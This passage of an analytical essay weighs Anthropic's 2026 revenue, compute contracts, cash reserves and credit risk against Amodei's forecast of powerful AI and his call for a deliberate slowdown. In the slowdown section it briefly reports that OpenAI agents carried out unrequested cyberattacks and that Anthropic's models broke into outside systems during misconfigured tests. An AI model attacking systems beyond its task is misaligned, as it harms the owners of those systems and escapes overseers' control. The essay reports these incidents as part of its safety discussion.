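A sceptic can accept all of Anthropic's numbers and still deny that they are strong evidence of progress towards powerful AI. On this view, the company found a tool that programmers like, charged for every use, and sold it through the clouds where large firms already had accounts. Customers then spent nine times as much because they moved from trials to daily use, which could happen even if the model had stopped improving. The history partly supports this view. Amodei said in February 2026 that the "country of geniuses" did not exist, and Anthropic's run rate has grown almost sixfold since then. Revenue up to that point, at least, came from something short of powerful AI, so growth of this kind is possible without it.

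The sceptic's account is less convincing about why customers moved from trials to daily use. AI programming tools were already on sale in 2024, but customers spent little on them because the models made too many mistakes on longer tasks. Better models must explain a good part of the growth, and the October rebound suggests that customers notice the difference within weeks. This shows that models have improved, but not that they will keep improving until they surpass Nobel-winning scientists, because a much more modest system could also be worth $81 billion a year to the firms that use it, which is about 0.2% of the value of knowledge work.

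Amodei's own argument about lag also makes revenue a less reliable guide to AI timelines. If large firms take a year or more to adopt a new capability, sales in 2026 partly reflect what Claude could do in 2025, and a forecaster who relies on revenue will recognize powerful AI later than others do.

The same filing contains more direct evidence about capability than revenue, which also depends on how many chips Anthropic could rent that month. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter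 as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose much less, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. The code figures are Anthropic's measurements of itself, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

### What 2027 revenue would fit the forecast

The forecast gives a date for the technology, so getting a revenue figure from it requires assuming a lag between the two. The next table uses the lags Amodei discussed with Patel. It takes "paying at scale" to mean a run rate of $1 trillion for Anthropic, the figure in Amodei's example, and assumes that the run rate grows at a constant rate from $81 billion in October 2026 until it gets there. The first column of results puts powerful AI at the end of March 2027, the latest date that fits the wording on Anthropic's 2025 web page. The second puts it a year later, within the one to three years that Amodei gave in February 2026.

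| Lag before revenue reaches $1 trillion a year | 2027 revenue if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 | 2027 revenue if it arrives in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $300 billion | $170 billion |
| Two years | $170 billion | $135 billion |
| Five years | $110 billion | $105 billion |

Only the top left figure would be hard to reach. It requires revenue to grow almost sixfold a year, faster than in the third quarter or October, and would make 2027 revenue more than five times the likely 2026 total. The $170 billion cases require growth of about 2.8-fold a year, a little slower than Anthropic's growth since May. If revenue stayed at its October level, the company would still book $81 billion in 2027, about three quarters of what the five-year cases require.

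Revenue near $170 billion in 2027 would fit powerful AI arriving in March 2027 with a two-year lag, or in March 2028 with a one-year lag. It would also fit a company that sells a good programming tool to more firms every month. Revenue around $300 billion would be harder to explain that way, though growth in the first half of 2026 was much faster and could be explained without powerful AI. Revenue under $100 billion would be evidence against the short lags, but almost none against the five-year lag.

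The table also assumes a constant growth rate, which makes 2027 revenue look like a better test of the forecast than it is. Sales might grow slowly until powerful AI arrives and then rise sharply, so 2027 revenue could be lower than any figure in the table and the forecast could still come true. Amodei's slow scenario, in which trillions in revenue come two years after powerful AI, roughly follows this pattern.

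Anthropic's valuation can make sense to investors with much less than tenfold annual growth. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that analyses private companies, estimated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. That means growing about 60% to 70% a year from 2026's likely total. By the end of its first day of trading, the company was worth $1.8 trillion, almost twice as much. If the revenue requirement doubles too, sales have to roughly double every year until 2030, which is very fast for a business of this size. Even so, a shareholder could have bought at $1.8 trillion without believing that powerful AI is a year or two away.

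## What an error costs in either direction

Anthropic has to order compute a year or more before it knows what customers will want, so it can't reverse a mistake about its growth as quickly as a shareholder, who can sell the same day. Its base case for 2026 was too low by a factor of four. Economists have a standard rule for buyers who must order before they know demand, which they usually explain with the example of a newspaper seller.

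### The ordering rule

The seller buys her papers in the morning, and any left over in the evening are worthless. If she runs out, she loses the profit on each extra paper she could have sold, which economists write as Cu (the u stands for "under"). If she has papers left, she loses what she paid for each of them, or Co (for "over"). One more paper earns her Cu if demand turns out to be higher than her stock, and costs her Co if it doesn't. She should keep adding papers until the expected gain and the expected loss are equal, which happens when the probability that demand is no higher than her order equals

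Cu / (Cu + Co)

If a paper costs $1 and sells for $3, Cu is $2 and Co is $1, so the ratio is two-thirds. She should order enough to satisfy every customer on two days out of three. For a price p and a cost c, *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) gives the ratio as (p − c)/p, which is the profit margin. A seller with a high margin should therefore accept a lot of leftovers.

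Unlike the newspaper seller, a company buying compute can use spare chips for research, and if it runs short it can often rent more at a higher price. *Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation* (2022) allows for both options, as salvage sales and emergency backup. Salvage reduces the cost of a surplus, which is a reason to order more, while backup reduces the cost of a shortage, which is a reason to order less. If the seller can get extra papers at midday for $2 each, running out costs her only an extra $1 per paper. Cu and Co are then equal, and she should order enough to meet demand on half of all days.

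We can roughly apply the rule using Anthropic's margins. In the first half of 2026, turning away a dollar of demand lost Anthropic 66 cents, the amount Tom's Hardware estimates it kept after all selling costs. Preparing for a dollar of demand that never came would have wasted about 15 cents. The lost profit divided by the sum of the two amounts is 66/81, or 81%, so a company with those margins should have enough compute to meet all demand in about four years out of five. Anthropic says it has consistently been short of compute.

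But Anthropic ordered the compute for that half-year when its margins were much lower. In the first half of 2025, it kept only 12 cents of each sales dollar after serving costs, and 2 cents after fees and marketing as well. The same calculation then gives a ratio of about 2%, which means ordering almost nothing. Anthropic's managers surely expected margins to improve, but any uncertainty about that was a good reason to order less. The 2026 margin may also be higher than it would be with enough chips, since a company with too few can use them for the customers who pay most.

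### What a limit on bankruptcy does to the order

The rule maximises average profit, which makes sense for a seller who can order again tomorrow. A bankrupt company can't, so a company may want to cap its probability of bankruptcy. If a year's compute costs more than the company's cash plus its sales, it can't pay. The largest order it can safely place is therefore its cash plus its sales in the worst case it insists on surviving. Amodei's rule of staying confident in the 10th percentile scenario is a limit of this kind.

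In the next example, which uses invented probabilities, a laboratory with $30 billion in cash orders compute for one year. Each $1 billion of compute that customers need brings in $3 billion after fees, as in Amodei's toy model, and any surplus earns nothing.

| Compute customers turn out to need | Probability | Profit if the laboratory orders $180 billion | Profit if it orders $90 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
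| $20 billion | 10% | −$120 billion | −$30 billion |
| $60 billion | 20% | $0 | $90 billion |
| $100 billion | 30% | $120 billion | $180 billion |
| $180 billion | 25% | $360 billion | $180 billion |
| $300 billion | 15% | $360 billion | $180 billion |
| Average | | $168 billion | $141 billion |

Ordering too little compute costs twice as much per unit as ordering too much (Cu is 2 and Co is 1), so the laboratory should order enough to meet demand with a probability of at least two-thirds. There is a 60% chance that customers need $100 billion or less and an 85% chance that they need $180 billion or less, so the laboratory orders $180 billion. But in the worst case sales are $60 billion, and the laboratory is $90 billion short even after spending its cash.

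Suppose the board will accept no more than a 5% chance of bankruptcy. The laboratory then has to survive the worst case, so it can order at most $90 billion of compute, which it could cover with $60 billion of sales and $30 billion of cash. This limit halves the order and reduces average profit by $27 billion, or 16%. It also leaves the laboratory short of compute in seven cases out of ten.

Every extra billion dollars of cash lets the laboratory order another billion of compute, until the order reaches $180 billion. So raising money can be worthwhile even for a company that isn't losing any. A board willing to accept a slightly higher risk of bankruptcy, one in ten, would order the full $180 billion at once. Two laboratories with the same forecast could therefore place very different orders, one twice as large as the other.

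If the laboratory could rent extra compute at twice the normal price, it would order only $100 billion even if its board did not fear bankruptcy. Amodei described a similar approach on the day of the listing, telling CNBC that Anthropic tries to "err on the low side and buy more on the spot market", according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*.

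Academic versions of the problem reach similar conclusions. *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (2018) adds a probability limit to the newspaper seller's problem and shows that it still has an exact solution. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) considers a buyer who knows only the average demand and its spread, and who plans for the worst pattern of demand that fits them. The more such a buyer dislikes losses, the further the order falls below average demand. When the spread is large enough relative to the average, the best order is zero. A laboratory couldn't order nothing and stay in business, but the result shows how much uncertainty alone can shrink an order.

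### What buying too little cost in 2026

Customers noticed the compute shortage first. By April 2026, Claude had suffered outages and Anthropic had stopped supporting outside agent platforms such as OpenClaw, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. These platforms use a lot of compute because they let a program call a model repeatedly with little human involvement.

OpenAI used the shortage to attack Anthropic. In a memo to staff that month, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute is showing up in the product" (quoted in The Indian Panorama's *AI market is ours*). She claimed that customers were seeing throttling and unreliable service, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* noted that nobody could independently verify this. In a separate memo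 to investors, OpenAI responded to Amodei's remark about reckless competitors by saying that, in hindsight, his caution looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive".

OpenAI was raising money and competing for the same customers, so it had reason to exaggerate. It had also cut its planned infrastructure spending through 2030 to $600 billion, less than half of what it had first promised, as Tangermann points out in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. OpenAI estimated that it had 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4, which isn't an enormous gap.

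Still, the charge was largely true. Anthropic had admitted that growth was hurting reliability, and in the third quarter it paid a premium to catch up. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, at least among companies that build on its models. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic gets 55% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs and OpenAI gets 31%, according to Observer. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, though, and based its estimate partly on a survey.

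Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. In the filing Rijo quotes, Anthropic attributes the change mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme.

The donation charge is unrelated to compute, and it is larger than the $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Adjusted operating income, which excludes items such as this charge, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). But it fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, probably because of short-term compute.

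Part of the $5.0 billion was not an extra cost of the shortage, because Anthropic would have paid something for the same chips under a long contract. It says only that short-term compute costs "significantly more". The shortage cost about $1.7 billion in the quarter if the short-term price was 50% higher, and $2.5 billion if it was double.

Anthropic can recover the cost of even expensive compute if it uses it to serve customers. In the first half of the year, it made almost $7 in sales for each dollar it spent serving them. At three times the usual price for compute, it would still have made about $2.30 per dollar, or $1.85 after partner fees and marketing. In a shortage, Anthropic probably loses more by turning away customers and postponing research, neither of which appears in its accounts, than by paying higher prices.

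### Revenue per compute dollar

Investors can track the balance between the two kinds of error through revenue per compute dollar, which is a period's revenue divided by all its compute spending, including research. This rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In the third quarter it fell to $1.71, on revenue of $16.96 billion and compute spending of $9.9 billion.

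That is a sharp fall for one quarter, but the higher price of short-term compute could explain all of it. If the price was 50% above normal, the same chips at normal prices would have given Anthropic about $2.06 per compute dollar, almost the same as in the second quarter.

The second-quarter figure probably included some short-term compute too. Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on compute that quarter, but only $4.9 billion on long-term compute in the third quarter. Unless its long-term spending fell, at least $0.7 billion of the second-quarter total was short-term. The most likely source is SpaceX, whose chips began arriving in May under a contract that either side can end in 2027. At the original price of $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX would account for $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute in the third quarter.

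If that guess is right, the ratio will come under more pressure soon. At SpaceX's full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Anthropic says it expects to use more short-term compute in the near term. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thinks Anthropic may return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses (Hindustan Times).

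But a rising ratio isn't always good news. Anthropic's long-term compute is fixed in advance, so the ratio rises whenever demand exceeds the forecast used to order it. A company could maximise the ratio by ordering very little compute and turning most customers away. The $2.08 partly reflects how useful Claude had become and partly how badly Anthropic had underestimated demand.

A fall in revenue per compute dollar is dangerous only when the figure approaches $1, where sales barely cover compute and leave nothing for partners or staff. If Anthropic's sales stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, the $70.7 billion due under its compute contracts in the year to September 2027 would bring the figure down to about $0.96. Signed payments average $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030, which would lower it to $0.58 at the same level of sales.

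### What buying too much would cost

Anthropic has a lot of cash to cover a mistake. thezvi points out that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion, so it had used up less than $10 billion in its entire history. On 30 September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, practically the same amount despite the operating loss. (The figure of about $96 billion in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* probably leaves out the short-term investments.)

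The listing then raised $81.3 billion, and business partners paid another $26 billion for shares in the private sale, according to The Tech Portal. Some of that $107.3 billion went to banks and to existing shareholders who sold. By Observer's figures, their combined share would have been about $2.5 billion at the middle of the original price range. Deducting about that much leaves Anthropic with roughly $105 billion, which brings its total to about $237 billion.

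The table compares that money with the $451.6 billion in signed contract payments due over the 51 months from October 2026 to December 2030. Revenue starts at $68 billion a year, and 19% of it goes to partner fees and marketing, as in the first half of 2026. Payments are spread evenly within the first 12 months and evenly within the remaining 39. In the last row, revenue stays flat until September 2027 and then doubles every year. These are calculations from Anthropic's figures, not a forecast.

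| Case | Revenue | Revenue after partner fees and marketing | Surplus or gap after signed payments | Lowest cash balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $288 billion | $234 billion | −$218 billion | $19 billion, at the end of 2030 |
| Doubling every year | $1.76 trillion | $1.43 trillion | +$977 billion | $234 billion, in early 2027 |
| Doubling, a year late | $0.90 trillion | $0.73 trillion | +$278 billion | $183 billion, in autumn 2028 |

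With no growth at all, Anthropic's cash would run out around December 2030. Before partner fees, salaries and other running costs, it would have $73 billion left at that point. The fees reduce that to $19 billion, which is less than the roughly $23 billion needed for those other costs over the period. That estimate comes from subtracting compute, fees and adjusted operating income from third-quarter revenue, which leaves a little over $5 billion a year.

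By then about $283 billion of Anthropic's signed payments would have gone to compute its customers didn't need, since compute at the third quarter's rate costs about $168 billion over the period. Its researchers could use the extra chips, so the money wouldn't be entirely wasted, but no customers would be paying for that research.

The failure would be slow. The company would still have about $200 billion at the start of 2028, after more than a year of flat sales, leaving its managers plenty of time to cut costs, renegotiate or find a buyer. If it survived until 2031, its signed payments would drop to an average of $30 billion a year, well below the $55 billion a year that flat sales would leave after fees. But most of those payments are probably due early in that period, so the relief might take a few more years.

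A fall in sales would be worse. If revenue dropped by half and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of cash in late 2029. But if sales grew by about 33% a year, sales after fees would cover all the signed payments to the end of 2030 without using any of the cash. Its sales grew by more than that in the third quarter alone.

In the doubling case, Anthropic would run short of compute again. Its $117 billion a year of signed payments supports about $243 billion of annual sales at the second quarter's $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. Revenue would pass that level in the summer of 2028, so Anthropic would have to place further orders during 2027, when it still couldn't tell whether the doubling would continue.

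### What the scenarios leave out

The table omits several things that would make the no-growth case worse. Its signed payments exclude deals without a fixed price, which could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. If Anthropic had to pay for all of them in equal parts from 2028 to 2031, the cash would run out around the end of 2029, a year earlier than without them. The scenarios also leave out taxes and the repayment of existing debt. Partners might demand a larger share, and a price war could cut the revenue from each unit of compute.

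The calculation leaves out other things that would help Anthropic. The company earned more than $1 billion of interest on its cash in the first half of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch), and it now has a lot more cash. It could leave the SpaceX contract in 2027. If the official total includes that contract in full, leaving would save around $90 billion, which is more than a year of losses in the no-growth case. Some of the conditional agreements might never start.

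Anthropic can also borrow. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks and options to issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Together, the $92 billion would pay for another year or more. But lenders are wary of companies with flat sales, and Anthropic warned in its filing that it may need more financing sooner than it had expected.

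Understanding AI describes the same two outcomes without the arithmetic. If revenue keeps growing exponentially, Anthropic can easily pay, and if demand is near saturation, it could struggle. The scenarios suggest this contrast is a little too stark, because Anthropic can survive many growth rates in between. It would struggle only if sales almost stopped growing, and even then not for several years.

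### What lenders think of the risk

Shareholders can tolerate a fair chance of failure because their gains have no fixed limit if Anthropic succeeds, but lenders earn only interest, so they focus most on the bad cases. In June 2026, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated some of the debt behind Anthropic's chip leases BB+, one step below investment grade, which is the minimum for many pension funds and insurers. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reports that KBRA had too little financial data for a full model and used a scoring system instead.

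The three largest rating agencies had not published ratings by late November. Bond-fund managers expect ratings in the double-B range, one or two steps below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management told The Business Times that Anthropic has "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". Amodei said at the listing that he hopes for an investment-grade rating one day. That rating would give Anthropic access to a market of $8.6 trillion, by NDTV Profit's figures, compared with about $1.7 trillion for junk bonds.

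Interest rates give a rough estimate of how likely lenders think a default is. In the June financing, the junior debt paid 8.5% and the senior debt, which Broadcom guarantees, paid 5.75%, so lenders charged about 2.75 points a year for Anthropic's own risk. If they expected to recover nothing in a default, that charge would cover a 2.75% chance of default each year, or about 13% over five years. Junior debt has since traded at yields above 10%, which raises the five-year estimate to about 20%.

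These estimates are crude. Investors want to be paid for bearing risk as well as for expected losses, so the true probabilities may be lower. But investors also expect to recover some money by selling the chips, which would make the true probabilities higher. The senior rate may also have changed since June. Still, the June figure is reasonably close to the one-in-ten bad case in Amodei's rule, which suggests that lenders and the company roughly agreed on the size of the risk.

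Selling more shares could also pay for a mistake, but the share price can fall just when the company needs the money. On 24 November, three days after the listing, the shares closed at $81.90, below the $83 offering price.

### Compared with the order Amodei rejected

From October 2027, Anthropic owes an average of $117 billion a year, about 12% of the trillion dollars a year that Amodei refused to order. That order would have started at the end of 2027, so this is a closer comparison than the $70.7 billion, or about 7%, that Anthropic owes in the year to September 2027.

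The 7% indicates how much has to go right for Anthropic. To pay for the order Amodei rejected, sales would have had to grow a hundredfold in two years. To cover the signed payments, sales have to slightly more than double by about 2028 and then hold steady. The first year of those payments is only 1.04 times the third quarter's annualised revenue, and the later average is about 1.7 times, or 2.1 times what is left after Anthropic pays its partners and marketing costs. The 7% doesn't measure how much Anthropic believes its forecast, because no supplier could have filled the larger order and Anthropic's revenue has grown about sevenfold since Amodei made up the example.

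A one-year delay in growth would have left Anthropic about $610 billion short in 2028 under the trillion-dollar order. Under the contracts it has signed, the same delay in the doubling case uses up about $54 billion of its $237 billion.

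## What a deliberate slowdown would do to the contracts

The year's delay in that scenario could happen because the technology advances more slowly than Amodei forecast, or because Anthropic chooses to hold it back. Since September 2026, Amodei has publicly argued for holding it back.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability,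 and they used it to make AI systems safer, the risk of something going seriously wrong could be much smaller.

Seven months earlier, he had told Patel that an error of a year could bankrupt a company that ordered too much compute. He was now asking for a delay of at least a year, with hundreds of billions of dollars of compute on order.

He repeated the commitment when the shares began trading on 19 November. Hindustan Times quotes him promising to take as long as safety requires and adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He said the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve.

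### The delays so far

Amodei says that Anthropic held back Mythos, then its most capable model, from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation is from a post on X discussed in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile essay by a programmer. The Indian Express (2026) reported from the S-1 that, after Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during misconfigured security tests, the company suspended some of those tests and some higher-risk training. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft.

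*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) gave more detail about what appears to be the same delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company had acted proactively, not in response to an incident, and would wait longer if necessary.

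He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of each measure's effect, from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the last two rows assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period when AI is automating AI research.

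| Measure | Who has adopted it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | Nobody yet; Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

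The first figure is tiny because Anthropic's other research continues while it waits, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Even the proposed law would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work, the milestone closest to powerful AI, by at most five months, well short of "an extra year or two".

Outsiders also can't verify the six-week pause. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before the listing. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. The S-1 is better evidence than the essay because a false statement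 in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares rose about 7% on the morning it became news, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

### Why a short delay costs little

The company that goes bankrupt in Amodei's example had ordered a trillion dollars of compute a year. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and its listing left it with roughly $237 billion in cash and short-term investments. Six weeks of compute at the contracted rate would cost about $8 billion, or 3% of that reserve.

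Anthropic would owe the $8 billion whether or not it delayed, so the cost of a delay depends on how it uses the chips in the meantime. As long as customers want more than it can serve, it can rent out the chips it isn't using for training.

Most of Anthropic's compute does not serve customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost about 15% of its $16.3 billion in sales, or $2.4 billion, which left about 73% of the compute spending for research and other uses. If the postponed run would have taken a tenth of all compute at the third quarter's rate of spending, a six-week delay would free about $460 million of compute, which could support about $3 billion of sales at the first half's prices. Anthropic probably couldn't sell all of it that quickly, and its researchers would want some for alignment work. It would also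 need the chips back in January.

The Mythos delay is the closest thing to a test of a deliberate slowdown. Revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, while Anthropic was holding back its best model. But it was still releasing other models, and compute was so short that a large new model might have been hard to serve anyway. The delay may also have hurt revenue growth later. Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, perhaps partly because rivals had caught up.

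Freed chips would help much less in a slowdown lasting a year or more, because Anthropic could not sell their capacity without a huge rise in demand. From October 2027 its signed payments average $117 billion a year. If it still used 73% of its compute for research and other work, moving half of that to customers would require about $285 billion of extra sales a year, 3.5 times October's run rate.

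### What slower releases would do to sales

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic says each new version of Claude has raised sales. If customers pay mainly for the newest models, a company that stops releasing new ones could lose revenue quickly while its compute payments keep rising.

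The 80% figure probably exaggerates that danger. Anthropic releases models so often that a customer who routinely upgrades will almost always be using a recent one. Without a new release, many of these customers would have stayed with the old model. If Anthropic released nothing for a year, whether they stayed would depend mostly on what rivals had released by then.

Customers probably would not wait long, because prices are falling quickly. The same newspaper cites a Morningstar estimate that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late October 2026, or about 85% a year. At that rate, if Anthropic left a model unchanged for a year, competitors would end up charging about a seventh as much for similar quality. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according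 to Epoch AI. Around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, so many of them could leave without breaking a contract.

However, Amodei's revenue lag would help Anthropic during a slowdown. If large firms take a year or more to adopt what Claude can already do, sales could keep growing for a while without a better model. Anthropic could also keep making its existing models cheaper to run, because pacing, as Amodei uses the term, limits how fast capabilities advance without ending technical progress.

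These effects would be weaker if every leading company slowed down together. Customers would have no better model to switch to, and prices would probably fall more slowly.

### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Amodei drew this distinction in September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which does not slow it down. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some.

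Anthropic warned investors more bluntly in its S-1, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. It also acknowledged that it needs to release increasingly capable models to attract customers and increase revenue.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. He wrote that it would accept the evaluators but considered the other steps useless unless the whole industry took them. He also reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop" (achieve recursive self-improvement), and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Such a plan would be in tension with the September essay, in which Amodei wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

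The November measures are a partial exception, since Anthropic adopted the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait without asking rivals to match them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence, though he grants that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that estimate, Anthropic could lose its lead by delaying a few months, and it would probably fall behind if it slowed down alone for a year.

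### Which payments could wait

None of the exit rights would help with a six-week delay, since the quickest requires 90 days' notice. In a slowdown of a year or more, Anthropic could use several.

- **SpaceX:** Leaving would save about $37 billion a year from mid-2027, but the chips would go back to a competitor, which could train its own models on them. Leaving to save money might therefore speed up a rival.
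- **Lambda:** Either company can currently end $34.9 billion of the agreement.
- **Agreements with conditions:** Some of the $213.8 billion in this group may never start. Anthropic can't count on that, because some of the conditions depend on the suppliers.
- **Broadcom:** Anthropic can't cancel the rent, but it can postpone some of it by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom. The notes cost more if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, so a slowdown that hurt sales could also make postponing the rent more expensive.
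- **Amazon:** The minimum is a single total for the whole ten-year term, according to Hindustan Times. Unless the contract also sets yearly minimums, Anthropic could spend less in a slow year and make it up later.

Anthropic would still owe Google and Microsoft their minimums and Amazon its total, but it could decline to sign new contracts. If sales doubled every year, Anthropic would have to order more compute during 2027. If it planned a slower 2028, it could skip those orders at no cost.

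### How strong the motive is

If Anthropic delayed a product, it would risk losing sales, as any company would, and it couldn't cut its costs to match. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 40 cents of each sales dollar on compute for work other than serving customers. A company renting chips month by month could save part of that by training less, but Anthropic has to pay for most of its chips regardless.

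That matters little for a delay of weeks. For a delay of a year or two, the effect depends on sales, as the previous section's scenarios show. If revenue stayed flat for two years and then doubled annually, Anthropic's cash would fall to about $121 billion in late 2029, before salaries and other running costs. The second flat year would cost about $62 billion. Anthropic could afford that, and slowing down alongside its rivals might well cost less, because customers would still be adopting what Claude can already do.

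If Anthropic slowed down alone and lost half its revenue to rivals, it would run out of cash in late 2029. Its managers would see the danger long before then and have a strong reason to resume training, even if the safety work was unfinished. The payments therefore give Anthropic a strong reason to avoid a long delay that its competitors don't share, but little reason to avoid the delays it has announced so far.

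Shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to release models faster. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and as a public benefit corporation Anthropic must balance profit against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An independent trust can choose most of the board. But Anthropic would still owe rent on its compute, and if sales fell far enough, it would have to raise more money. New lenders could refuse unless it went back to releasing models.

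## Whether the spending shows that Anthropic believes its forecast

Anthropic's customers and creditors can push it to keep buying chips and releasing models, whatever its managers think about powerful AI. That pressure makes the contracts weaker evidence of what they believe. People can read the contracts in four main ways, and each has a decent case.

The orders could be evidence that Anthropic believes its forecast, because it would lose a lot of money if the forecast were wrong. It would owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $279 billion even if Claude stopped selling, and its orders total $900.9 billion, about 11 times its October run-rate revenue. In February 2026 Amodei explained, with figures, how a company that orders too much goes bankrupt, and Anthropic signed most of these contracts over the next nine months. He would probably not have accepted that risk unless he expected extraordinary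 demand.

The orders could also be too small for the forecast, as Patel argued, which would suggest that Anthropic doubts it. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that training one leading model would take five gigawatts, which would cost $50 billion to $75 billion a year at Amodei's price. But Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cites internal projections, which Anthropic shared while raising money, of about $80 billion in cloud costs through 2029. That would pay for five gigawatts for a year to a year and a half, with nothing left for serving customers. Anthropic has since signed contracts for far more, but its earlier budget seems too small for a company that trusted its own estimate.

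Amodei says Anthropic is unsure only about when the revenue will come. This accounts for some details that are harder to explain under the other readings. Anthropic has protected its research, rented expensive chips for a few months at a time, valued the right to leave a large contract, and raised cash long before it needed it, as a company would if it believed in the technology but feared that the revenue would come late.

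The most mundane explanation is that the orders follow present demand, in which case they are weak evidence that Anthropic believes its forecast about powerful AI. Any company whose product sold out every month would order more chips. Anthropic's managers could believe the forecast, doubt it or disagree about it and still sign the same contracts.

### Believers and doubters

Spending is evidence for a belief only as far as it is likelier with the belief than without it. To apply this to Anthropic, imagine 100 companies in its position whose managers share Amodei's hunch that powerful AI is one to three years away. Imagine another 100 whose managers expect Claude to keep selling well but think powerful AI is at least ten years away. Call them believers and doubters. The likelihood ratio compares how many of each would have signed contracts like Anthropic's:

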